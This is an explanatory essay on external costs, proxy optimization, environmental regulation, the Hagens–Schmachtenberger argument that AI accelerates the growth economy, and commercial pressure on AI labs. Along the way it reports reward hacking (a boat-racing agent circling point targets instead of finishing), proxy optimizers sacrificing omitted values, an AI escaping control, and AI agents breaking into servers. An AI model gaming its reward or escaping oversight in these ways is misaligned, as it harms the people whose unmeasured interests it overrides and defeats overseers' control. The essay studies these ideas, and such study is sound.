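A small example shows what an external cost does and why it is hard to remove. A factory can sell any quantity at a price of 10 per unit. When it is making q units, one more costs q to make, so the owner expands to 10 units, where the next unit would cost as much as it sells for. She takes in 100 and spends 50, leaving a surplus of 50. But each unit also does 4 worth of harm to the neighbours, who lose 40 in all.

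| Units made | Factory's surplus | Harm to neighbours | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The best output is 6 units, where the cost of making one more unit plus the harm it does (6 + 4) equals the price. The four units the owner makes beyond that earn her 8 and cost the neighbours 16. A tax of 4 per unit corrects this because it makes 6 her most profitable output, whether or not she cares about the neighbours.

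The factory is worth more to everyone together at 10 units than at none, so the example doesn't support banning it. But if each unit did 6 worth of harm, the neighbours would lose 60 and the factory would be worse than no factory, though the owner would still make 10 units and earn 50. Her profit is the same in both cases, so no one can tell from it whether the factory does more good than harm.

The tax raises the net benefit by 8, but it is politically difficult because it cuts the owner's surplus from 50 to 18, and she would spend up to 32 to stop it. If there are 400 neighbours, each gains only 0.04 from the cleaner air, and perhaps another 0.06 if the government shares out the revenue, so few of them will go to a meeting to support the tax. A rule limiting the factory to 6 units would cost the owner only 8, which helps to explain why polluting industries prefer limits with free permits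 to taxes.

### How large the external costs are

External costs don't appear in company accounts because nobody charges for them, so economists have to estimate the harm and then put a price on it. In 2023 the International Monetary Fund estimated that fossil fuel users worldwide had underpaid by about $7 trillion in 2022, roughly 7 percent of world output. Less than a fifth of this was subsidy in the ordinary sense. Most of the rest was uncharged damage from air pollution and climate change.

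Estimates of climate harm alone vary widely, mainly because of the *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future harm. At 2 percent, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today, and at 1.5 percent as $226. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at three discount rates. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives projected emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and cement for the year. Multiplying that amount by each EPA estimate gives a rough total for the harm from those emissions.

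| Discount rate | Harm per tonne | Harm from a year's emissions | Share of world output (about $120 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 | $4.6 trillion | 4% |
| 2% | $190 | $7.3 trillion | 6% |
| 1.5% | $340 | $13.0 trillion | 11% |

The calculation is crude because the EPA's figures are for emissions in 2020, when a tonne probably did less harm than later tonnes will, and they leave out damage that nobody knows how to price. But the table shows that an apparently technical choice about how much weight to give future people can nearly triple the answer.

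Estimates of harm from air pollution depend on a similar choice. Economists usually value a death by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, and poor people can't pay much. A death in Lagos can then count for a fraction of a death in London, so the estimate shares the market's bias towards people with money. Politics also affects which harms governments recognize. The EPA has reversed its finding that greenhouse gases threaten human health and welfare, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

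Even the highest of these figures is much smaller than world output. They support the claim that the growth economy is misaligned, but they don't show that it does more harm than good. Someone who believes it does more harm must argue that the estimates omit the most important losses, such as extinct species or a small chance of climate catastrophe. That is a reasonable position, but it depends on how much those things matter, which the price estimates can't settle.

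### What happens to whatever a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a more general version of the problem, in which a person cares about many attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot. The robot keeps improving the attributes it was told about, limited only by what is physically possible. The paper analyzes when this leaves the person worse off than before.

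Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to improve only revenue and engagement. The total value of the four rises at first, then levels off and falls, because the system keeps diverting limited space and attention from diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and value eventually fell each time.

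They then prove that this must happen under three conditions. First, resources must be limited, so that beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Second, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when people value each extra unit of something less than the one before. Third, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, a robot that pursues any fixed proxy omitting something people value eventually makes them worse off, whatever method it uses. The loss has no limit if the omitted attribute can fall without limit.

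For example, suppose two goods share a budget of 10, where *a* is things people buy and *b* is things without a price, such as clean rivers and free time. Their true value is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before. The proxy measures only *a*.

| *a* | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
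| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |

Someone who starts in the first row and watches *a* rise to 5 will conclude that the proxy works very well, and it does for a poor society with few goods and plenty of clean rivers. Pursuing the proxy further then undoes all the gains. If *b* could fall to 0.01 instead of 0.1, the value would drop to about −2.3.

The result depends on the formula. If the true value were *a* + *b*, people could replace rivers with goods one for one and lose nothing, since the total would be 10 in every row. So the theorem shows that the outcome of the growth economy depends on whether people can replace what it uses up, not that the outcome must be bad.

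Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also keep the limits on resources fixed, whereas economic growth relaxes them. In the example, growth could in principle make up for the damage, but with *b* at 0.1, *a* would have to reach 250 to bring the value back to 3.22. Protecting *b* takes far fewer resources. If the budget doubles and *b* stays at 5, the value rises to 4.32. The example therefore supports environmental protection much more clearly than an end to growth.

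Two of the paper's remedies resemble ordinary regulation. One is to forbid the robot to change anything off its list, as a law might forbid any further loss of wetland. Gains in the proxy are then real gains, but somebody has to know what to protect. The other is to let the person revise the list at regular intervals, as legislatures do when they tax a newly discovered pollutant. For this to work, the list must contain what people care about most at the time of each revision, and the robot mustn't waste resources, change the world too quickly for people to react, or interfere with their freedom to revise the list. Companies that lobby against regulation violate the last condition, and under the condition about speed, any acceleration of the economy is dangerous in itself.

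A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system with a valuable final goal and an intermediate state on the way to it. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, then a long period without any. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being in the intermediate state, the policy that scores best on the proxy is to stay there for ever. This formalises the old complaint that people want money for what it buys but can end up accumulating it instead.

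### Contracts with gaps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot follows its instructions exactly, while firms work among laws, customs and neighbours. That difference is central to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who argue that directing an AI and directing an employee or a firm are versions of the same problem. In each case, somebody writes an incomplete description of what they want. Economists call such agreements *incomplete contracts*. They are incomplete because people can't foresee every situation, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels to each of these reasons in AI design. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it circled the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

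The economics of contracts also suggests giving smaller rewards for proxies that work badly under pressure, such as exam results. A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to invent faults, so it may do better to pay a flat wage, even though repairs are easy to count. The same reasoning is an argument against tying executives' pay closely to the share price, even though the share price is a convenient measure.

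The paper's main example is a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room. It will knock over a vase in its path if nobody thought to include vases in the reward. A human worker with the same contract walks around the vase because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. The society around her fills the gap in her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call Google "also an artificial agent" and argue that society fills gaps in its incentives in a similar way. When its software labelled photographs of black people as gorillas, the company had reason to care because its customers, advertisers and employees did.

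This describes how companies behave better than the idea that they pursue only profit, and it also explains where they do most harm. Customers and staff punish a company for an insult that everybody can see, but they are much less likely to punish it for its part in a tenth of a degree of warming that a million companies cause together.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also acknowledge a difference between people and AI systems. A human agent has her own interests, so her employer has to give her a reason to serve his. An AI system seems to start with only the goal its designers give it, although a conflict can arise if that goal differs from the one they meant. More recently, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise describes specifying an AI's rewards as closely related to designing incentives for an employee.

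### The record of redirecting the economy

Hagens thinks new rules and prices are unlikely to solve environmental problems unless societies first deal with their financial and social problems. Environmental regulation has had mixed results, so its record can be used to test this claim.

The clearest success is the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, because they were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the substances the treaty controls. The world economy has more than doubled in size since 1987. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. When scientists detected new CFC emissions in the 2010s and traced many of them to eastern China,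 authorities there acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

But the Protocol's original rules didn't cover effects on the climate, and many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments added these gases to the treaty in 2016, almost 30 years after the original agreement, which is the kind of revision that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. Emissions of fluorinated gases, the family that includes hydrofluorocarbons, were still rising in 2025, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

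Carbon pricing has been a partial success. Governments either tax emissions, as in the factory example, or issue a limited number of permits that firms can trade. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 such schemes, each of which compared emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the price. On average, introducing a price reduced emissions by 10.4 percent. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this lowered the average to 6.8 percent. An earlier review, without a formal method for combining results, estimated the effect at 0 to 2 percent.

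The corrected figure is probably the better guide, though the evidence has gaps. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues judged that 46 percent of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but removing those studies hardly changed the average. They found evidence for only 20 of the 73 schemes in force in 2023. They also found that the level of the price did not explain why some schemes worked better than others, whereas in the factory example a higher tax always cuts output further. How well a scheme works seems to depend largely on local circumstances, and few studies have examined what happens when an existing price rises.

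An effect of 7 percent is respectable given how little most governments charged. The European Union's permits cost an average of $20 a tonne over the period of the studies, about a tenth of the EPA's middle estimate of the harm from each tonne. But the effect is a one-time reduction, not an annual one, and most schemes cover only part of a country's emissions. The European scheme covers 38 percent, so if its measured effect of 7.3 percent applies only to those emissions, it has reduced Europe's total by less than 3 percent. Australia repealed its carbon tax two years after introducing it.

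Regulation has so far failed for greenhouse gases as a whole. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, very slightly less than in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) reports UNEP's caution that this doesn't show that emissions have peaked. Fossil fuel emissions rose, and the total was flat partly because wildfires released less than the year before. The Global Carbon Project expects total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, to rise to 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, even though fossil fuel emissions may dip.

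According to the Mail & Guardian's summary of UNEP's report, limiting peak warming to between 1.7 and 1.8°C would require cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 45 percent by 2035. Governments' current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent if kept. The gap between those pledges and current policies has narrowed, but largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement.

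Regulation has had some effect despite these failures. UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions, according to Scripps News. But the policies have been too few and too weak to outweigh growth in everything they don't cover.

CFCs were much easier to control than carbon. A small number of companies made them, for a limited range of products. Replacements existed or were close, and the companies that made CFCs could sell the replacements instead. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed controls for years, then supported international limits in 1986 and went on to sell substitutes. An oil company can't turn its oil fields into solar panels, so it has reason to fight limits, like the factory owner who would spend 32 to stop the tax. Fossil fuels also supply most of the world's energy, and almost every voter buys them.

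The Protocol also changed the competitive incentives. Its members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive, and they paid for much of the transition in poorer countries. Climate agreements have mostly lacked both features, so a country that taxes carbon heavily may lose its steelworks to one that doesn't. In 2026, the European Union began charging for the carbon emitted in making some imports. This reduces the disadvantage for its firms at home but not in export markets.

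Hagens's pessimism therefore fits carbon better than CFCs, because the two differ in how much they cost to replace and in who loses when they are replaced. Those costs can change. Since the Paris Agreement of 2015, global renewable electricity capacity has grown three times as fast as expected, and solar capacity seven times as fast, which gives more companies a reason to want strict limits on carbon. Government policy doesn't always support this shift. In the United States, the Trump administration has ended tax credits for solar and wind projects and ordered coal-fired power stations to stay open longer than planned.

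## How AI could speed up the growth economy

If growth already outruns environmental rules, a technology that speeds up growth could do a lot of harm even without a harmful goal of its own. In May 2023, on the podcast The Great Simplification, Nate Hagens and Daniel Schmachtenberger argued that AI is such a technology. They presented little data, but they described several mechanisms that can be tested against later evidence.

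### The turbo button

Hagens compared AI to the turbo button in a video game. He thought it would make many processes more efficient, and that the savings would lead to more consumption and carbon emissions. He expected the faster pace of everything else to have a much larger effect than the electricity and water that AI systems use, which other people worried about.

Schmachtenberger gave the example of a mine that would narrowly lose money. Suppose a tonne of metal sells for 100 but would cost 105 to extract from a certain deposit, so the metal stays in the ground. If AI cuts the cost by a tenth, to 94.5, a company can profit by mining it. Each tonne then takes less effort to extract, but the company has cleared a forest to open the new mine.

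He also argued that AI improves a wider range of other tools than any earlier invention did. A nuclear weapon doesn't make its owner better at bioengineering, but computing can improve drones, drugs, marketing and the chips that do the computing. AI extends this because it supplies some of the intelligence that people use to invent tools. This generality also helps people with bad aims, since software that makes a supply chain efficient can also show a saboteur where to break it.

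Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, and the earlier ones were slow to show results. Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. So Schmachtenberger's argument is a better reason to expect a large effect eventually than soon.

Hagens asked why climate campaigners weren't discussing AI as something that could raise atmospheric carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million within a decade. In 2023 the level was about 420 and rising by roughly 2.5 a year. Reaching 500 by 2033 would take an average rise of 8 a year, so emissions would have had to multiply almost immediately. His question wasn't a forecast, but it suggests how large an effect he had in mind.

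### Growth or narrow goals

The two men disagree about what AI is accelerating. Hagens thinks the root problem is the economy's compulsion to grow, while Schmachtenberger thinks it is the pursuit of narrow goals and calls growth an "epiphenomenon", or by-product. In his account, someone who builds up a surplus to be more secure makes a rival less secure, so the rival builds up a surplus too, and the first has to respond. Total consumption rises even though neither wanted it to.

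He gave the example of an organization that fights hunger and has to show how many people it feeds. It can increase that number by using fertilizer that washes into the sea and kills the fish. Officials who refuse to use the fertilizer may lose their budget to officials who will. Nobody in this example is greedy, and the organization may not be seeking profit or growth.

Schmachtenberger's version helps fill a gap in the argument that the economy is an optimizer, because rivalry is a plausible reason why many separate pursuits of money would add up to rising total output. It also applies to feudal and communist societies, which damaged their surroundings too. But rivalry existed for thousands of years before rapid growth began, so Hagens's account of fossil fuel explains the timing much better.

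The disagreement affects the remedy. If growth is the root of the problem, AI would pose little danger as an accelerator in an economy of constant size. But if narrow goals are the root, two countries with flat economies could still use AI to ruin each other. Schmachtenberger and Hagens returned to the question in a second conversation in July 2024, and Schmachtenberger now described the root as "maximizing returns on power". He said that empires did this by conquest before markets existed and that AI might one day do it without markets.

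Schmachtenberger doesn't think better measurement can solve the problem. He argues that even if a government added inequality and carbon to GDP, a powerful optimizer would still destroy whatever the measures left out. That is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved, though they also found that revising the measures regularly can work under certain conditions. Schmachtenberger relies instead on wisdom, which he describes as the difference between what the best set of measures recommends and what people ought to do, but this description doesn't explain how to close that gap.

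### Is the market already a superintelligence?

In the last half hour of the 2023 conversation, Schmachtenberger said that firms, states and the world as a whole are already "a general autonomous superintelligence" that runs on people instead of computer chips. The market pays some people to search for new ways to make money and others to exploit the ones they find. He compared this to the search and optimization algorithms in AI.

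Hagens had called the superorganism mindless, so this was a considerable change to his theory, and he and Schmachtenberger didn't settle it. A few minutes later Schmachtenberger said they hadn't finished answering whether the whole market is a superintelligence, but he didn't pursue the question.

He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and the market does well by that definition. It produces vaccines, films and container ships, and no individual could make all three. It is harder to defend calling the market "autonomous". He says the system serves the collection of everybody's narrow goals, but that collection isn't itself a goal. The market supplies cigarettes to people who want to smoke and lung surgery to people who want to survive smoking, with no overall goal that determines which should take priority.

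Schmachtenberger thinks AI also adds a new kind of danger, because a system could escape control and pursue goals of its own.

He proposes a "third attractor" as a way out. He thinks AI directed by markets will push more costs onto nature. A central AI could in principle track all of those costs and plan production accordingly, but whoever controlled it would face no checks. He wants a third arrangement, relying on computing as democracy once relied on the printing press, in which people coordinate well enough to prevent global catastrophes while power stays divided.

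He specifies little else. He doesn't say who would make decisions, how anyone would enforce them, or why a country that expected to win an arms race would join. He admits that putting it into practice is "tricky" and ends by recommending the physicist David Bohm and the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist on perceiving wholes rather than parts.

There are also options between free markets and a central planner. The treaty that phased out CFCs left markets in place and limited one thing they could do. Schmachtenberger suggested a similar approach in 2024, a law that would require closing a megawatt of fossil energy for every new megawatt of renewable energy. Hagens replied that the world couldn't maintain its current energy use under such a law. He is right if the law counts capacity, because a megawatt of solar capacity produces far less energy in a year than a megawatt of coal capacity can. A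 law that counted the energy delivered would largely avoid this problem.

### How Hagens came to worry about AI

At the end of the 2023 conversation, Hagens apologized to Schmachtenberger. For years he had thought limits to growth mattered more than AI, and he hadn't understood how AI and the superorganism were connected.

Hagens then added AI to his existing theory. In 2024 he compared it to a larger straw in a milkshake, the same comparison he had made earlier for shale drilling. The drinker gets a little more milkshake, but mostly finishes it sooner. In a May 2025 talk, *8 Faces of AI*, he repeated the comparison and said that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive. He expected a currency crisis or a geopolitical break to come first.

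Hagens's tone had changed by February 2026, when he responded to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data centre. Hagens described this AI as a "cognitive layer" that the superorganism was building to go with its fossil-powered muscles. He complained that the essay had almost nothing on energy, water or materials. He also argued that aligning the models isn't enough, because courts, regulators and company boards determine what people do with them. By then he ranked AI almost level with nuclear war as a risk to society.

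He also connected AI to his theory of debt. He suggested that governments owe more than they can repay through ordinary growth and are therefore betting on AI to produce extraordinary growth. If so, they will be reluctant to slow AI down even when they fear it. He called this speculation and offered little evidence for it beyond talk among financiers at Davos.

In September 2026, Hagens and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, discussed whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy thinks no one could. Hagens still called AI one piece of a larger puzzle, but he increasingly saw it as "a primary hurdle" to a benign future. He said he liked using AI but wished nobody had invented it. When he asked whether shortages of energy and metals might slow AI down, Yampolskiy answered that it would reach human level before it met those limits.

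Hagens's theory now predicts that AI will speed up growth and also that scarce energy will end it. These predictions are compatible because faster extraction brings the end forward. But the theory is hard to test, since either a boom or a slump would fit it. The separate effects he describes are easier to check.

### Oil and copper

In the 2024 conversation, Schmachtenberger divided AI's environmental effects into three circles. The innermost is the energy and materials that AI itself uses. The next is the use of AI in mining, oil and other damaging industries, and the outermost is growth in the whole economy.

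For the middle circle, he said that 92 percent of oil companies have major contracts with AI companies, but gave no source. Contracts reveal little about output in any case. There are better figures, though most come from companies or banks with an interest in the subject:

- In 2017 the IEA estimated that digital technology in general, including AI, could cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20 percent and raise the amount that companies can technically recover by about 5 percent.
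- In 2024 Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could lower the oil price at which new production becomes worthwhile by about $5 a barrel. It based this on the gains of early adopters.
- The mining company Freeport-McMoRan used machine learning to adjust the mill at its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona. The consultancy McKinsey, which worked on the project, reported that the mill then processed about 10 percent more ore a day and recovered slightly more of the copper in it.

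The copper result was measured, but it compares one mill before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. The oil figures are forecasts. Together they make Schmachtenberger's mechanism credible and suggest that its effect is moderate.

Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a carbon tax of $12 a tonne adds about $5 to its cost. If Goldman Sachs is right that AI could save $5 a barrel, AI could cancel the effect of such a tax on new oil fields. A government would then have to charge $24 a tonne for the same effect. Cheaper extraction therefore makes the oil industry a stronger optimizer by Flint's definition, because the industry can absorb larger disturbances.

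Cheaper extraction doesn't always increase the total damage. If new low-cost mines push down the price of copper, some expensive old ones will close, and copper is also used in wind turbines and electric cars. AI can also reduce the harm from each barrel of oil. Schmachtenberger himself mentioned sensors that detect leaks along gas pipelines. Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, said AI had helped it avoid up to a million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions over 2022 and 2023, though its customers release more than that by burning one day's production.

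### Advertising and electricity

Schmachtenberger, like Stross, blames advertising for much of the harm social media does, and he thinks Facebook would have developed very differently without ads. He also says companies can manufacture demand. If so, AI that improves advertising could raise consumption.

AI seems to make advertising more effective. Meta said in July 2025 that a new AI model for choosing adverts had raised conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases) by about 5 percent on Instagram and 3 percent on Facebook. These figures come from Meta itself, which has an interest in reporting good results because it sells the adverts.

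A 5 percent rise in an advertiser's conversions must increase total consumption by much less than 5 percent. A runner who sees a better advert may buy one brand of shoes instead of another, or buy shoes and skip a restaurant meal. Total spending rises only if people save less, borrow more or work longer, which some probably do. Even without increasing total spending, better advertising could increase environmental harm, for example by persuading people to spend their holiday money on flights.

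The innermost circle gets the most public attention. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their share to reach just under 3 percent by 2030. Their demand can badly strain a local grid, and Schmachtenberger mentions Virginia as an example, but he and Hagens both consider electricity use the least of the three effects.

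The outermost circle could be by far the largest, but Schmachtenberger's case for it is his weakest. He relies on Garrett's rule that more wealth always requires more energy, but the rule overpredicted the rise in energy use in 2025. He also cites forecasts that Nvidia will be worth $10 trillion and Tesla $25 trillion, but those are share values, which can rise without any increase in energy use. The effect depends on how much AI raises output and on what the extra output does.

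### The factory with cheaper production

The factory with the unhappy neighbours shows when faster growth is harmful. The owner sells each unit for 10. When she is already making *q* units, one more costs *q*, so she stops at 10 units, where that cost equals the price. If AI halves the cost to *q*/2, she expands to 20 units, where *q*/2 equals 10. She then takes in 200 and spends 100, so her surplus doubles from 50 to 100.

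If each unit does 4 worth of harm, going from 10 to 20 units doubles the total from 40 to 80. But if the total harm is 0.4*q*², where *q* is the number of units, it rises from 40 to 160.

| | Units made | Factory's surplus | Harm to neighbours | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| After AI, harm of 4 per unit | 20 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| After AI, harm of 0.4*q*² | 20 | 100 | 160 | −60 |

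The same invention leaves people better off overall in one case and much worse off in the other. The claim that AI makes a tolerable economy harmful therefore depends on harm rising faster than output. If growth already did more harm than good, AI would make things worse even if harm rose only in proportion to output. For example, with harm of 6 per unit, doubling output would double the net loss from 10 to 20.

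How fast harm rises with output depends on the kind of harm. Some harms rise faster than output. A river can dilute a little waste, but beyond a certain point the fish die. Most economists also think each further degree of warming does more damage than the last. Harm from air pollution may rise more slowly than output, since an extra dose seems to do less additional harm in a filthy city than in a clean one.

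In this example, AI also makes regulation more valuable. After AI, a tax of 4 per unit would cut the factory's output from 20 units to 12 and bring the net benefit to 36. Going without the tax lowered the net benefit by 8 before AI and lowers it by 16 after. Even with harm of 0.4*q*², AI would be beneficial under the right tax, raising the best output from about 5.6 units to 7.7 and the net benefit from about 28 to 38. Cheaper production does the damage shown in the table only because the owner doesn't pay for the harm.

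### How much AI has raised output

In some jobs the gains are clear. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour. Gains in programming have been harder to measure. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools. In a repeat of the experiment, reported in early 2026, programmers from the first trial were about 18 percent faster with AI, though the margin of error included zero. METR distrusted the new result, partly because programmers were keeping tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI, which is weak evidence that the tools had become useful.

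Most firms surveyed by early 2026 reported little or no benefit from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. In a survey of chief executives published by the accounting firm PwC in January 2026, 56 percent reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and only 12 percent reported both.

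Executives may not know how their staff use AI, and both surveys covered weaker systems than those on sale by late 2026. But AI can't yet have had a great effect on the world economy if most executives hadn't noticed it speeding up their own companies.

Building AI has affected output more visibly than using it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. The economy could still have grown without AI, since some of that money and labour would have gone into other things. But AI was adding to demand for steel, chips and electricity well before most of its users reported any gain.

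Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks, saving about 14.4 percent of the cost of each. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of only 0.66 percent over the decade. His method mostly leaves out new kinds of work and AI that speeds up research, so the result is probably too low if AI keeps improving quickly. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would raise world output by 7 percent over ten years.

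Amodei imagines growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, which Hagens doubts is physically possible. At those rates the economy would double every four to seven years, and energy use would stay level only if the energy needed per unit of output fell by 9 to 17 percent a year, compared with nearly 2 percent in 2025. Hagens's doubts about energy are much better founded here than in his argument against ordinary growth of 3 percent.

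### Emissions AI could save

AI could also cut emissions by running power grids and factories more efficiently or by helping engineers design better batteries. The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide adoption of existing AI applications could reduce energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5 percent, several times what it expects data centres to emit. It also said that nothing currently ensures such adoption, and that rebound effects could undo some of the benefit, for instance if self-driving cars drew passengers away from trains.

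Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues are more hopeful. In their peer-reviewed paper *Green and intelligent* (2025), they estimate that AI could cut emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, mainly by speeding up the spread of cleaner technologies such as solar power, meat substitutes and electric cars. They estimate that AI's own electricity use would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

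Comparing emissions savings with data centres' emissions covers only the innermost of Schmachtenberger's circles. He and Hagens would say that the extra output matters more, and whether they are right depends on how large it is. For a rough estimate, suppose emissions rise with output according to the three-quarter power rule that Hagens uses for energy. Then 7 percent more output, as Goldman Sachs predicted, would raise emissions by about 5 percent and cancel the IEA's whole saving. A 1 percent increase, which is nearer to Acemoglu's estimate, would cancel only about a seventh of the saving. At the growth rates Amodei imagines, the saving would disappear within a year.

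The calculation probably overstates the problem if clean energy keeps spreading, because extra output will then produce less carbon. But it may understate the problem because the 5 percent assumes far wider adoption than is now under way, while companies have every reason to use AI to raise output. Hagens and Schmachtenberger are right that efficiency alone won't guarantee lower emissions. A binding limit on total emissions would, and AI would then make it cheaper to stay within that limit.

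## Commercial pressure on the companies that build AI

Hagens and Schmachtenberger focused mainly on what AI does for the growth economy. If that economy is as strong an optimizer as they think, it should also affect AI, because competition for customers and investors would determine which systems companies build and how carefully. We can use recent events to test the prediction that AI companies will drop safety commitments that weaken their market position, and that no company will stop work alone while its rivals carry on.

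### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies are developing the same kind of AI. Each can be cautious, testing and securing every model before going further, or it can race. They share a market worth 12. If both behave alike, each gets 6. If only one races, it has better models and gets 10, leaving 2 for the other. But each company that races also risks causing a serious accident. On average, this risk costs the public 6 and each of the two companies 2, because an accident turns customers and regulators against AI in general.

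| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by being cautious. A therefore gets 2 more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both were cautious. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public loses 12 when both race and has no say in the decision.

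The trap depends on who pays for accidents. Racing gains a company 4 in market share, so the company benefits as long as its own loss from the accidents it risks is less than 4. Here that loss is 2. If courts also made each racing company pay for the public's loss of 6, its total loss would be 8, and both companies would be cautious whatever they thought of each other.

Limited liability weakens this deterrent for very large accidents. Suppose the risk is a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs the public 600 and each company 200, which gives the same averages as before. After its own loss, a company worth 250 has only 50 left to pay the public, which averages 0.5. Racing then costs it an average of 2.5 and is still worthwhile. Lawsuits should therefore make companies careful about AI agents that break into somebody's servers, but much less careful about a catastrophe that would bankrupt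 them anyway.

Even if A knows for certain that B is cautious, A still gets 8 rather than 6 by racing, so verification doesn't help by itself. It helps when the companies compete repeatedly and each promises to be cautious only as long as the other is. A company that breaks the promise gains 2 in the first round and then loses 4 in every later round, because its rival races too. Keeping the promise is better if the company values each round's earnings at more than a third of the previous round's. If cheating went unnoticed for four rounds, that threshold would rise to about three quarters, so inspectors who catch cheating early make cooperation much easier. But the threat of retaliation won't deter a company that expects to win for good in this round, perhaps because its AI is about to start designing better AI without help.

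Companies also don't have to care only about money. If A's directors counted half of the public's loss as their own, racing would add the equivalent of 5 to A's losses, and they would choose caution. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks that caution can benefit a company commercially. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "race to the top", in which he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. In the game, caution would be the better choice if it attracted researchers worth more than 2. Amodei concedes, though, that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom.

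### Structure, pledges and revenue

OpenAI's corporate history fits the prediction fairly well. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 so that it wouldn't need to earn a return. In 2019 it added a company whose first investors could make at most 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and removed the cap. Investors had pushed for the change. SoftBank, which was leading a $40 billion investment, had kept the right to cut the investment to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

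Investors didn't get everything, however. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI gave up its plan to free the company from the non-profit's control. The non-profit still appoints the board, and on safety questions the directors must consider only the company's mission, not the shareholders' returns.

Anthropic's change of policy is a closer match. In 2023 the company pledged to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outgrew its safety measures. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, which limits the commitment to cases where pausing would do little harm to its competitive position.

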